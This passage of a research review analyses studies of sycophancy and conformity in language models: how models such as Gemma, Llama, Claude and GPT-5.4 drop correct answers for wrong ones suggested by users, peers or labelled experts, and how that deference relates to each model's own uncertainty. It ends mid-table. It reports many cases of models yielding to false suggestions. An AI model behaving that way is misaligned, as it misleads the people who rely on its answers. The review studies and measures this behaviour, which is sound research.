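*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) used this formula as its standard. It gave a Gemma and a Qwen model 200 questions each from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, along with a suggestion from "an independent predictor". The prompt stated how often the predictor was right and that its errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options. At a stated accuracy of 25%, which is chance level with four options, the suggestion should have had no effect, yet both models moved substantially towards it. They did so even at a stated accuracy of 0%, which implied that the suggested answer was wrong. Gemma 3 also gave undue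 weight to a coin toss, in a different task with fewer options.

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) found that models differ widely in how much a source's stated accuracy affects their deference. It presented wrong answers from a source that the prompt described as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and scored each model's susceptibility to them. A Gemma model's score rose from 1.3% at 20% stated accuracy to 8.8% at 50% and 58.6% at 90%. A Claude model scored 2.6%, 2.1% and 20.3%. GPT-5.4's scores barely changed, at 7.4%, 7.0% and 9.6%, and Qwen3-32B followed sources of low and high stated accuracy at similar rates.

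Gemma's low score at 20% is consistent with its drift towards a predictor that is never right, because a suggestion can make an answer more likely without making it the most likely one. Such shifts do not show up in experiments that record only the final choice.

GPT-5.4's flat scores are harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the stated accuracy, or it may have been so sure of most answers that even a source with 90% accuracy gave it no good reason to switch, which would be rational. Distinguishing these explanations would require the model's own confidence on each question, which the experiment did not take into account.

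## Experiments that measure the model's own uncertainty and then contradict it

To test the first prediction, researchers first ask a model each question on its own and record its confidence or the spread of its answers. They then ask again with an opposing answer in the prompt. Models tend to give up uncertain answers more often than confident ones. It is harder to show that the opposing answer caused the difference, because an uncertain model is also more likely to change its answer when asked the same question again.

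### Asch's experiment in writing

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, turned Asch's line-matching task into a written quiz. The prompt described an experiment with up to ten participants and listed the same wrong answer for everyone who had gone before the model. In the basic version, the answers came without remarks that might convey confidence or doubt. When the paper appeared at a conference in July 2025, Zhu and colleagues described themselves as the first to show that language models conform more when they are less certain.

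The study tested four small open models (Llama 3, Mistral 0.3, Qwen2 and Gemma 2). For factual questions, it used only those the model had answered correctly on its own, so any move to the group's answer was a mistake. The models conformed more as the group grew, on political opinions as well as facts. To check that the quiz format was not confusing the models, the study also gave Llama 3 a version in which the other participants' answers were random. In that version, Llama 3's accuracy barely changed as the group grew.

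On MMLU, researchers measured each model's confidence by the log probability of its first answer. Models were more confident on questions where they resisted groups of every size than on questions where they conformed at least once (p < 0.001). Llama 3 showed a similar pattern on open-ended questions, where the researchers estimated confidence from the agreement among its repeated answers.

Llama 3 also conformed more in the MMLU subjects where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.78 between accuracy and conformity across 57 subjects. The conformity test used only questions the model had answered correctly, so it gave up correct answers more readily in its weaker subjects. This is consistent with the rational benchmark, because a correct answer in a weak subject is more likely to have been a lucky guess.

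Zhu and colleagues cite Baron and colleagues for the claim that people, unlike models, conform less when they are uncertain. But Baron's participants conformed far more on the hard version of the task when they had money at stake, which agrees with Zhu's finding that models conform more when uncertain.

Zhu and colleagues replaced the list of identical answers with one sentence stating that all the previous participants had chosen B. Conformity fell substantially, even though the prompt still gave the number of participants and so contained the same information. The models had apparently been responding in part to the repetition of the letter B. Repetition, like evidence, should displace a weakly preferred answer more easily than a strongly preferred one. The confidence result therefore fits the first prediction but doesn't show that uncertain models used the group as a source of information.

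The experiment also compared models before and after instruction tuning. A base model has learned only to continue text, and instruction tuning then trains it to follow requests and hold a conversation. All four models conformed less after instruction tuning. The reduction was large for Llama 3 and Gemma 2 and small for Mistral and Qwen2, which had conformed little to begin with. This is surprising because instruction tuning often includes rewards for answers that people rate highly, and many researchers blame those rewards for sycophancy.

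Tuning also made Llama 3 less likely to agree with a single user. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a trivia question, the base version agreed 63% of the time and the tuned version 25%. Models can therefore defer often without tuning. But this doesn't prove that tuning never adds sycophancy, because a base model may just be continuing the pattern of a conversation in which everyone says the same thing.

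### Switching and answer entropy

Comparing two groups of questions shows only the direction of the effect. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured its size with a test called MUSE. They took 921 questions on medical diagnosis and 631 on treatment from MedXpertQA, and 844 on economics and 789 on business from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They cut each question from ten options to four, keeping the correct answer and three randomly chosen wrong ones.

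They put each question to a model 100 times at a temperature of 1, without letting it write out any reasoning, and calculated the answer entropy. For GPT-5.4, the only commercial model of the seven, they saved money by asking 50 times and using 300 questions from each set. Suppose a model answers A 70 times, B 20 times and C 10 times. Its entropy is

H = −(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.16 bits.

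Entropy is 2 bits, the maximum, when the answers split evenly among four options, and 0.08 bits when one answer in 100 differs from the rest. The paper is not entirely clear on whether the entropy covers the four options or the original ten, but its curves reach about 2 bits, which suggests four.

After the model chose one of the four options, Guo and colleagues added a fifth, which was always wrong, and asked the model to choose between the new option and its first answer. The switch rate is the percentage of questions on which the model took the new option, whether or not its first answer was right. Each cell in the table gives the switch rate at zero entropy, followed by the rate at any entropy above zero.

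| Model | Diagnosis | Treatment | Economics | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 37.1 / 50.5 | 32.2 / 43.1 | 13.5 / 40.9 | 22.8 / 33.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 39.9 / 53.2 | 26.2 / 32.0 | 11.8 / 29.1 | 14.1 / 17.4 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 25.2 / 25.4 | 23.2 / 32.5 | 7.4 / 21.4 | 7.4 / 8.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 48.9 / 67.2 | 45.0 / 56.4 | 20.0 / 60.6 | 40.4 / 61.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 10.4 / 14.8 | 10.9 / 11.0 | 5.6 / 12.4 | 4.9 / 4.6 |
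| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9 / 48.2 | 24.3 / 54.5 | 7.0 / 77.2 | 10.0 / 53.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.6 / 18.1 | 9.8 / 16.3 | 5.5 / 21.9 | 13.9 / 29.9 |
| Average | 29.0 / 39.6 | 24.5 / 35.1 | 10.1 / 37.6 | 16.2 / 29.9 |

In all four subjects, models switched more often on average when they were uncertain. The difference was about 11 percentage points on each of the medical sets, 14 on business and 27.5 on economics. Llama 3.3 had the largest increase, from 7.0% when certain to 77.2% when uncertain on economics. But its overall switch rate on economics was 9.9%, which implies that it was uncertain (had positive entropy) on only about 35 of the 844 questions, or 4%.

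Other models hardly responded to their own uncertainty. Granite's switch rate was flat on diagnosis and nearly flat on business. Olmo's was flat on treatment and slightly lower when it was uncertain on business. Olmo rarely switched at all, although it was often unsure on some question sets, where its answers varied on about three quarters of the questions.

Guo and colleagues call switching at zero entropy "pure sycophancy" and attribute it to training on human ratings. They call switching at positive entropy "uncertainty-driven conformity" and argue that other studies overestimate sycophancy by counting the two together. The overestimate is small by their own figures. Leaving out every uncertain question lowers the average switch rate by only two to three percentage points, for example from 31.3% to 29.0% on diagnosis and from 12.6% to 10.1% on economics. Most of the switching in this experiment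 happened at zero entropy, at least for the models that were usually certain.

The wording of the second prompt also affects what the switch rate measures. Guo and colleagues describe it as pushback from a user, but in the main experiment it only asked the model to "consider this alternative option" and then re-evaluate the question. The prompt contained no claim that the new option was right. The model could have inferred that the user thought it might be, since people who offer an alternative often do, or it could have read the prompt as a request to choose from a longer list. Guo and colleagues also tried more assertive and authoritative wordings, which generally increased switching.

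### Plausible and implausible suggestions

Guo and colleagues also varied how attractive the new option was. They ranked the nine wrong options for each question by how often the model had picked them when it could see all ten options. In the "top" version, the new option was the wrong answer the model had picked most often, and the first four options included the next three. In the "bottom" version, the new option and the wrong answers among the first four were those the model had picked least often. Models switched more in the top version, both at zero entropy and above it. At zero entropy, they switched about as often in the bottom version as in the main experiment, where the options were chosen at random, because models rarely spread their answers over more than a few of the ten options.

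A rational model would also switch more readily to a suggestion it already found plausible. The benchmark compares the model's probability for the suggested answer with its probability for its own answer, which entropy does not measure. Suppose an adviser is right 90% of the time on five-option questions and spreads their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Their advice multiplies the odds of the suggested answer against any other by 36. If a model gives A 95% and E 5%, its entropy is only 0.29 bits, but after the adviser suggests E, the probability of E rises to 65% and the model should switch. If the model instead gives E only 0.1% and splits the rest evenly between A and B, its entropy is about 1 bit, but it should reject E. Some of the flat results in the table may come from models that were unsure which of two answers was right but were confident that the suggested one was wrong.

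The top version has a more specific flaw. If a model had chosen the same wrong answer every time from the ten options, that answer ranked first, so the researchers withheld it at first and then introduced it as the suggestion. The model had to choose another answer, then switched to its preferred one when it appeared. MUSE counts this switch as conformity, although the model was only returning to its original choice. In the main experiment, this can happen only about one time in nine when the model's preferred answer is wrong, because the new option is chosen at random from the nine wrong answers. It would be much more common in the top version and may account for part of the increase at zero entropy.

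### When a consistent answer is wrong

A model that always gives the same answer (zero entropy) can still have good reason to change it, because the answer may be a misconception. Switching at zero entropy is therefore not always sycophancy. Under the benchmark, the model should defer to anyone who is right more often than it is on such questions, and its consistency matters only as evidence of its accuracy.

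In some models, giving the same answer repeatedly is a poor sign that the answer is right. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B's raw token probabilities in the latitude task were far too extreme, and they had to divide its log-odds by 3.3 to match its confidence to its accuracy. On that scale, an answer with a 90% chance of being right has a raw probability of 99.93%. If MUSE sampled that answer 100 times, all the samples would be identical, giving zero entropy, about 93% of the time. The same would happen about 36% of the time for an answer with an 80% chance of being right. These figures come from a smaller Gemma on a different task, but they show how a model can appear certain even when it has a substantial chance of being wrong. Gemma 3 27B, which Guo and colleagues tested, gave identical answers on around 90% of questions.

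The average switch rate at zero entropy was 29.0% on diagnosis but only 10.1% on economics, a further sign in the table that zero entropy does not mean the same thing in every subject. The same models were tested in both subjects, so a fixed tendency to please users, learned from training on human ratings, does not explain why they switched almost three times as often on diagnosis. The difference would make sense if the models' consistent answers were less often right on diagnosis and their internal probabilities reflected this too slightly for 100 samples to detect. Accuracy at each level of entropy would help to test this explanation, but Guo and colleagues do not report it.

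They acknowledge that they tested only instruction-tuned models, so they can't show that tuning caused the switching at zero entropy. Zhu and colleagues' comparison suggests that base models might have switched even more. Guo and colleagues call this switching normative influence, but whether that label fits depends on evidence about social pressure that MUSE does not provide.

### Asking again without an opposing answer

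The switching at positive entropy has a different problem. Some of it may be plain instability, and MUSE had no condition that measured this.

A model that ignored other people's opinions would still sometimes switch answers if it couldn't tell which option was right. It would switch half the time if it picked at random between its first answer and the new option, and one time in five if it had weak but stable preferences among all five options, since it would then switch only when the new option was its favourite. The average switch rates at positive entropy, between 30% and 40%, fall inside that range. Most of the uncertain questions were presumably not pure guesses, so some of the switching is probably a response to the suggestion. But only the rates well above 50%, such as Llama 3.3's 77.2%, are too high for guessing to explain. Even those could reflect a preference for whatever the prompt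 mentioned last, which Kawada and Kellis observed in other models.

A suitable control for MUSE would show the model all five options from the start and count how often it picked the fifth. For each question, researchers could then subtract that rate from the switch rate.

Zhu and colleagues' experiment distinguishes conformity from instability better, though not completely. They used greedy decoding, which always selects the most probable token, so random sampling could not change an answer. They also counted a change as conformity only if the model switched to the group's answer, and an unstable model would often have switched to a different wrong option. However, each question appeared with nine different group sizes, and they classed the model as conforming on a question if it switched to the group's answer even once. Low-confidence answers are more likely to change whenever the prompt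 changes. The quiz format did little harm to overall accuracy when the other participants gave random answers, but Zhu and colleagues do not compare the confidence of the answers that changed in that version with the confidence of those that didn't.

In the clearest control, Kumaran and colleagues hid both Gemma's first answer and the adviser's answer, so Gemma had no new information. It still changed some answers, but less often when its initial confidence was higher, and the decline was nearly linear. MUSE attributes this relationship to conformity, but here it occurred without an opposing answer.

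When Gemma was shown an opposing answer, however, it almost always switched if its confidence was below a certain level. Over a narrow range above that level, it became much more likely to keep its answer. Instability cannot produce this pattern, because a model that chooses afresh between two options should change a fifty-fifty answer only about half the time. The advice therefore had a large effect of its own on uncertain answers, which supports the first prediction, at least for Gemma on questions about latitude.

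The same experiment suggests that instability may be less of a problem in ordinary chats, where the model can see its earlier answers. Gemma never changed its first answer when it could see that answer and received no advice, so the opposing advice caused all of its switching when the answer was visible. MUSE also kept the model's first answer in view, so repeating the question might have produced few changes there too. But MUSE told the model to choose between two named options, which encourages reconsideration more strongly than Gemma's prompt did.

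### Easy and difficult diagnoses

Some researchers vary the kind of task instead of measuring the model's uncertainty. In *A controlled trial examining large Language model conformity in psychiatric assessment*, Hadar Shoval, Gigi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o three visual tasks that they considered progressively less certain: finding the circle most similar to a target, deciding whether a brain scan showed a meningeal tumour, a renal cell carcinoma or no pathology, and judging from a child's drawing of a house whether the child had depression, ADHD or typical development.

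GPT-4o did each three-option task ten times under three conditions: alone, after five peers had all given a wrong answer, and after five peers had given a mix of right and wrong answers.

| Task | Alone | Five wrong peers | Mixed peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | 10 of 10 correct | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Brain scan | 10 of 10 correct | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Child's drawing | 10 of 10 correct | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

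Hadar Shoval and colleagues conclude that conformity intensifies with diagnostic uncertainty, but they did not measure GPT-4o's uncertainty. The first column shows that the model gave the correct answer ten times out of ten in every task, so by the standard of MUSE it was equally certain about all three. The first prediction is about the model's own uncertainty, so it doesn't matter here that psychiatrists may disagree more about children's drawings than radiologists do about tumours.

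The peers also differed between tasks. They were fellow participants in the circle task, doctors in the scan task and psychiatrists in the drawing task, so GPT-4o may have yielded to expertise in the last two. The researchers based the correct answers for the drawings on expert consensus, whereas a circle's size doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Agreement among five psychiatrists was therefore evidence about the correct answer, and GPT-4o would have had an unusually good reason to defer to them.

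The differences between tasks are also imprecise, because ten trials per condition are too few to distinguish five correct answers from four. Fisher's exact test on the published counts gives p = 0.09 for the scan versus the drawing after five peers answered wrongly, and p = 0.03 for the circles versus the drawing. The study shows that GPT-4o could abandon answers it always gave correctly when alone, but provides little evidence that the model's own uncertainty determined how often this happened.

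### Separating sycophancy from rational updating

A user's opinion is evidence, so a model that moves towards it may be updating sensibly, and the number of times it switches answers can't alone show whether it moved too far. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate how much of the movement occurs because the opinion is the user's. They asked models for the probability of an outcome, such as a successful negotiation, or the probability that an action was morally or culturally acceptable. Each prompt included some relevant evidence, followed by no opinion, a named third person's opinion, or the user's opinion.

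They measured each shift in log-odds, which tests the first prediction better than a switch rate does. According to the benchmark, an adviser of given accuracy adds the same amount to the log-odds however sure the model was. An uncertain model will switch more often even if it gives the adviser the same weight as a confident model would, because it needs less evidence to cross 50% probability. A rising switch rate therefore doesn't show that uncertainty makes a model trust others more.

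| Model | Shift when a third person gives an opinion | Further shift when the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

All six models moved further towards a user's opinion than towards the same opinion from a third person. If each model started at 50%, this extra shift would take the smallest Llama to 76% but GPT-4o mini only to 52%. GPT-4o mini moved mostly in response to the opinion itself, whoever held it, whereas nearly all of the two Llama models' movement depended on the opinion being the user's.

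Atwell and colleagues define sycophancy as this further shift, but favoring the user isn't always irrational. A user who asks about a negotiation may have been present at it, whereas the third person was identified only by a common first name. Atwell and colleagues also compared each final probability with the one Bayes' rule gives from the model's own earlier estimates. That calculation includes the evidence in the prompt but gives the opinion no weight, so a model that gave a well-informed user's opinion the right weight would be counted as wrong.

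The researchers then trained the smallest Llama to give probabilities consistent with its own estimates. This largely removed its special treatment of users, with the further shift for users falling from 1.16 to 0.12. But it also made the model much more easily swayed by third persons, for whom the shift rose from almost nothing to 0.66.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that this general responsiveness explains most of what researchers call factual sycophancy, meaning a model's shift towards a user's unsupported false belief. They tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two of Anthropic's Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on MMLU-Pro questions that each model answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer. The models also adopted false answers from sources other than the user, and did so more often when the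 source seemed more reliable.

To test whether a model was trying to please the user, the experiment varied who would see its answer. Some prompts stated that the user would see it and might respond, and others that only a private grader would. To check that the models understood the difference, the experiment included questions about the instructions and a small game in which the best move depended on who received the answer. The user's false belief had about the same effect in both conditions, which counts against the idea that models agree to get a good reaction. But all the prompts stated that only factual correctness would affect the score, which removed much of the incentive to please in either condition. Training could also have left models with a habit of agreeing regardless of who sees the answer.

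Shapira and colleagues found that models which yielded less to users also yielded less to good sources. In a test where half the suggestions were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from users and 27% of those from sources such as experts and textbooks. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% from users and 98% from the sources. Shapira and colleagues note that the two models might differ in how strongly they hold their own answers, which is the first prediction applied to differences between models. The experiment did not measure Opus 5's confidence, so it can't show whether Opus 5 adopted fewer suggestions because it is less sycophantic or because it was surer of what it knew.

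To get round this, the researchers compared each model's behaviour before and after they changed its instructions or weights. Instructions to resist users' opinions also made the models less responsive to reliable sources, and the two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 among the four models from OpenAI and Anthropic). In two smaller open models, the researchers set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophantic answers. The models then yielded less to users, but they also accepted fewer corrections from experts, reference works and tools, while their general abilities barely changed. A separate search for the weights behind deference to reliable sources found about a third of the same 1,000.

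This suggests that deference to users and deference to good evidence partly depend on the same mechanism, but it doesn't show what that mechanism controls. Removing the weights could have reduced either the discounting of the model's own answer or the effect of the suggestion, the two terms in Kawada and Kellis's equation. If the models had mainly stopped discounting their own answers, they would defer less to both users and experts, even if their estimates of each source's reliability hadn't changed.

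## Experiments that vary who speaks and how sure they sound

Prompts don't usually include an adviser's accuracy. A prompt may mention that the adviser is a cardiologist, that she is certain, or that four colleagues agree with her, and the model has to infer her reliability from these cues. According to the second prediction, the model should defer less when the cues suggest that she is unreliable. Researchers can test this by changing a few words of the prompt while keeping the suggested answer the same. Because a word like "expert" doesn't specify how often the adviser is right, most of these experiments can show whether a model responds to a cue but not whether it responds by the right amount.

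### Experts, friends and other models

The most direct test of speaker labels is *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, in which Bajaj and Tiganj put 900 yes/no questions to Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. A third of the questions tested reading comprehension (BoolQ), a third needed several steps of reasoning (StrategyQA), and a third asked for moral judgements (ETHICS). Each model first answered every question alone. It then answered again with a prompt saying that the user had asked one, three, five or nine friends, domain experts or other language models, who had all given the same answer. Bajaj and Tiganj chose at random, for each question, whether that answer was right.

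The table gives the share of questions on which models agreed with nine sources who were wrong.

| Questions | Nine experts | Nine other models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Nine friends had about as much influence as nine other models, within two percentage points on every set. Larger groups had more influence than smaller ones.

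The four models would have made some of these errors without advice. They got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong on their own, and on a yes/no question every wrong answer matches the wrong advice. Wrong advice from nine models therefore added only about 5 percentage points to the error rate, and wrong advice from nine experts added about 25. On the moral questions, the models' unaided answers differed from the official ones in 13% to 38% of cases, so much of the 38.7% may not be deference.

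In a second experiment, the prompt reported that a human and another language model had given opposite answers. Each question appeared twice, once with the human right and once with the other model right, so the human contradicted the tested model's original answer in half the prompts. Models changed their answers 4% to 13% of the time. When they did, they switched to an expert's answer in 81% to 95% of cases, but to a friend's in only 28% to 40%. The next table, calculated from the published rates, shows how often each adviser overturned the original answer.

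| Who contradicted the model | Who agreed with it | Reading | Reasoning | Moral judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Another model | 13.0% | 13.4% | 20.6% |
| Another model | Expert | 1.3% | 0.8% | 4.7% |
| Friend | Another model | 3.2% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Another model | Friend | 4.9% | 4.9% | 13.8% |

The models apparently deferred to another language model a little more than to a friend. But in the published example prompt, the language model's answer comes last, and Kawada and Kellis found that later messages carry more weight. If the order never changed, it could explain the language model's advantage over the friend, but not the experts' advantage, because their answer came first.

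For Llama 3.3 on the reading questions, Bajaj and Tiganj also measured the token probabilities of "YES" and "NO". The log-odds moved towards the wrong answer by an average of 7.97 when nine experts gave it, 3.70 when nine other models did and 2.31 when nine friends did. If Llama treated the nine as independent, the rational benchmark would produce these shifts for experts who are right 71% of the time, models who are right 60% and friends who are right 56%. The true figures may be closer to 50%, since raw token probabilities can be far too extreme, as Gemma's were in the latitude task.

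In the conflict experiment, a wrong expert moved Llama by 2.98 towards the expert's answer. With a friend, the shift was almost zero (0.09) when the friend was wrong and 2.48 away from the friend when the friend was right. Llama had no information about which friends were right, so the difference probably arose because any disagreement lowered its confidence in its original answer, which was usually correct. Averaging the two figures for friends roughly cancels this effect and leaves a shift of about 1.2 towards the other model.

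### What the word "expert" is worth

The experts in this experiment were right half the time. A model that knew this should have ignored them, and it made an avoidable error whenever it switched from a correct answer to theirs.

But the models could not have known this, because each prompt was separate and none revealed whether earlier experts had been right. A model could judge the experts only by their label, and outside the experiment, nine experts who agree about a question in their field are seldom all wrong. If each is right 80% of the time and they judge independently, their combined log-odds are 12.5, enough to overrule an answer the model holds with 99.99% confidence. On those assumptions, the models deferred to the experts too rarely. The assumptions may be too generous, since real experts share errors, and for the reading questions the model was given the relevant passage. The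 experiment measures how much weight the models give the label, but whether that is too much depends on how accurate and independent one thinks experts are.

Giving other models less weight is also defensible, since nine language models may have learned from much the same text and share the same errors. But the four models themselves answered about nine in ten of the reading and reasoning questions correctly, so the label "another language model" was little reason to expect wrong answers. In the experiment by Zhong and colleagues, the prompt stated the advisers' accuracy, and human and AI advisers had equal weight. Models may therefore use the label mainly to estimate accuracy when it isn't stated, which is informational influence. The two studies used different models and tasks, though, and nobody seems to have tested conflicting labels and stated accuracies within this design.

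Newer models also respond to the kind of source, as Shapira and colleagues found with Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.

### Labels that carry no expertise

Models might defer to experts because of their expertise or because they are human. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on nine tasks, from a written version of Asch's line-comparison task to logic puzzles. Seven peers all gave the same wrong answer. In one version, the prompt told the model that it was an AI assistant in a group study and labelled each peer as an AI assistant or a human participant. In another, the prompt labelled peers by model family, so a Llama model, for instance, faced either Llama or GPT peers. In a third, the prompt assigned the model to "Group Blue" and the peers to Group Blue or Group Green, without explaining what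 the groups meant.

The table shows the share of trials in which a model switched from its own answer to its peers' wrong one. Without labels, the share was 13.3%.

| Label | Peers from the model's own group | Peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| Blue or green | 16.4% | 4.2% |

Wrong AI majorities were more persuasive than wrong human ones. This is consistent with the experiment by Bajaj and Tiganj, in which humans had an advantage only when they were experts. The figure for human peers did not differ significantly from the figure without labels, perhaps because models assume that unlabelled participants in a study are human, as Soffer and colleagues point out.

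The colour results are harder to reconcile with the second prediction. A green label cut conformity by about two thirds, although it gives no information about how often someone is right. A model that used labels only to estimate accuracy should have ignored it. Mentioning two groups may suggest a relevant difference between them, or the models may have recognised a famous type of psychology experiment and reproduced its usual result. Either way, a label can change deference without giving the model any stated reason to revise its estimate of the source.

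These effects came from prompts that required an immediate answer. When the models reasoned step by step, conformity without labels fell to 6.7%, and most of the group effects became too small to distinguish from chance. The models still conformed slightly more to blue peers (8.0%) than to green peers (4.8%).

### Removing the speaker

All these comparisons assume that a model reacts to someone's opinion. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested this assumption by comparing claims attributed to speakers with the same claims attributed to no one. They used seven sets of questions and six small open-weight models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters). After a model answered a question, they inserted six lines that each asserted the wrong answer it had found most plausible, then asked again. The lines either had no source ("The answer is B") or were attributed to numbered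 people, chatty named peers, or a panel of expert professors. The figures below cover only questions that the model first answered correctly.

| What came before the second answer | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| Six assertions of an option that did not exist | 15.2% |
| Six assertions with no source | 66.5% |
| Six assertions by numbered people | 57.4% |
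| Six assertions by named, chatty peers | 66.8% |
| Six assertions by a panel of experts | 79.4% |

Attributing the text to the panel of experts raised the rate by only 13 points over the same text with no source, and attributing it to numbered people lowered the rate. When the researchers hid the answer options and let two of the models answer freely, the panel's advantage shrank to about 2 points. Comparing the experts only with the request to double-check would have made their effect look like 69 points.

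However, models may infer a source even when none is given. In a chat, text that follows the model's answer normally comes from the user, so models could take "The answer is B" as a correction by the user or a line from an answer key. That would also explain why it was more persuasive than "Person 1: The answer is B". Hu and Qu reply that bare assertions were nearly as effective as assertions credited to an expert, but we would expect that result if models treated bare assertions as authoritative.

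Hu and Qu's most informative comparison, run on two of the models, kept the six lines identical and changed only the clause introducing them. The models abandoned about 99% of their correct answers when the clause credited the lines to an expert or a retrieved reference, 91.5% when it credited a person, 85.3% when it credited a database, and 52.0% when it called them an "unrelated random string". This ordering fits the second prediction, except perhaps for the database. The 52.0% figure does not fit, because a random string is not evidence and should have had no more effect than a request to double-check. Hu and Qu consider most of the effect informational in Deutsch and Gerard's sense. But if a model gives up half its correct answers to text that the prompt describes as random, some of the effect is probably a response to the words themselves, whatever their source.

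The same study only weakly supports the first prediction. Given one question on which a model switched its answer and another on which it did not, the model had been less confident about the first typically 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even when initial confidence was above 99%, the assertions without a source overturned 52% to 70% of correct answers. As with MUSE's zero-entropy answers, very high token probabilities in small models may coexist with considerable uncertainty.

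### How likely the model already thinks the peer's answer is

Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025), in *Herd Behavior*, set out to vary both the model's confidence in itself and its "perceived confidence" in a peer. Perceived confidence was the probability the model had given to the peer's answer before hearing from the peer. The term is misleading, because the peer in their main experiment expressed no confidence. The experiment therefore provides little evidence on the second prediction, but it fills a gap in tests of the first, because this probability measures how plausible the model finds the particular answer it is asked to accept, which answer entropy does not.

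The researchers gave GPT-4o mini about 19,400 multiple-choice questions from three factual and three opinion-based datasets and recorded the probability it assigned to each option. They then told the model that another agent had chosen its own most likely option, its second most likely, its least likely, or one drawn at random according to its probabilities. GPT-4o mini changed its answer on 3% of questions when the other agent agreed with it. It changed its answer on 48% when the agent chose the second most likely option, 33% when the option was drawn at random, and 29% when the agent chose the least likely option. Four other OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 nano, also switched more readily to the second most likely option than to the least likely one.

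Switching was most common when the model had little confidence in its own answer and relatively high confidence in the peer's, as the benchmark requires. Cho and colleagues write that a larger gap between the two increases conformity, but their definitions imply the reverse. The model's own answer is by definition the one it finds most probable, so the peer's answer can never score higher, and the gap is smallest when the model is unsure and the peer's answer is a close rival. They show the pattern in a chart but don't report how well the gap alone predicts a switch. The pattern is also still linked to ordinary instability, because a close rival is the answer a model would most often switch to unprompted.

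Other prompts described the education or expertise of the peer, who always chose the second most likely option. GPT-4o mini switched 51% of the time when the peer had a graduate degree, 48% for a college degree and 46% for a high school diploma. Expertise mattered more on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 very difficult science questions, where the model switched 72% of the time for an expert in the relevant science, 58% for a peer without a description and 46% for an expert in another field.

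Other descriptions also made the peer more persuasive without making its answer any more likely to be right. On the same questions, the model switched 71% of the time when the prompt called the peer an employer and 71% when it called the peer an employee, though neither label implies any knowledge of physics. On MMLU-Pro, an employer (57%) was slightly more persuasive than an expert in the subject (55%).

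### Confident and hesitant peers

A peer's tone is another cue to reliability. Zhu and colleagues varied it in their written version of Asch's experiment, where the other participants gave the same wrong answer in four ways. Asked for the oldest college in Cambridge, they might reply with just the name ("Kings"), in a neutral sentence ("I think it is Kings"), with confidence ("I am sure it is Kings") or with doubt ("Kings? perhaps"). The researchers compared the tones on MMLU questions.

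All four models conformed more when peers answered in neutral sentences than when they gave bare answers, although the sentences added no information. They conformed even more when the sentences sounded confident. Compared with neutral sentences, hesitant ones reduced conformity in Gemma 2 and Llama 3, which fits the second prediction, but increased it in Mistral and Qwen2.

The result for Mistral and Qwen2 goes against the second prediction. One possible reason is that the hesitant wordings are more conversational, and a natural tone had already proved persuasive. Another comes from Deutsch and Gerard's footnote about tasks that are hard for everyone. If several participants are unsure, the question is probably difficult, and the model may lose more confidence in its own answer than in theirs. The experiment did not measure the models' confidence after they had read the replies, so it can't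 test this second explanation.

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) showed four small open models the responses of six peers. None, two, four or six of the peers gave answers, evenly split between right and wrong, and the rest said only that they weren't sure. When all six were unsure and nobody had suggested an alternative, Mistral, in the same version that Zhu and colleagues used, changed its answer 44% of the time. Llama 3.1 also changed 44% of the time, slightly more than when all six peers gave answers (39%). On average across models, stated confidence fell furthest when every peer was unsure. Peers' doubt can evidently unsettle a model even when there is no answer for it to conform to. This explanation looks weaker for Qwen, since Qwen2.5, a successor to the model in the tone test, changed only 7% of its answers when all six peers were unsure.

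Expressed doubt may also explain a result from an experiment by Zhu and colleagues on trivia questions. They added a second wrong answer to the user's message, so that the user trusted the answer to be one thing "or" another. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 then agreed with the user on 12% of questions, down from 25%. A user who names two possibilities is admitting uncertainty about which is right, which gave the model reason to trust the user less, though the researchers present the extra answer as a dissenting voice.

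### Authority when the model is sure and unsure

If models treat a speaker's authority as evidence, it should change their answers mainly when they are unsure, because less evidence is needed to change an uncertain answer. Guo and colleagues could test this with MUSE because they knew how much each model's answers varied before the challenge.

They compared the neutral request of their main experiment with two stronger wordings. The assertive one had the user say "I believe the correct answer is" the new option. In the authoritative one, the attending physician or a panel of senior economists had "just reviewed this question" and suggested it. On the economics questions, the resulting increase in switching took a different form in different models:

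| Model | Effect of greater authority |
|---|---|
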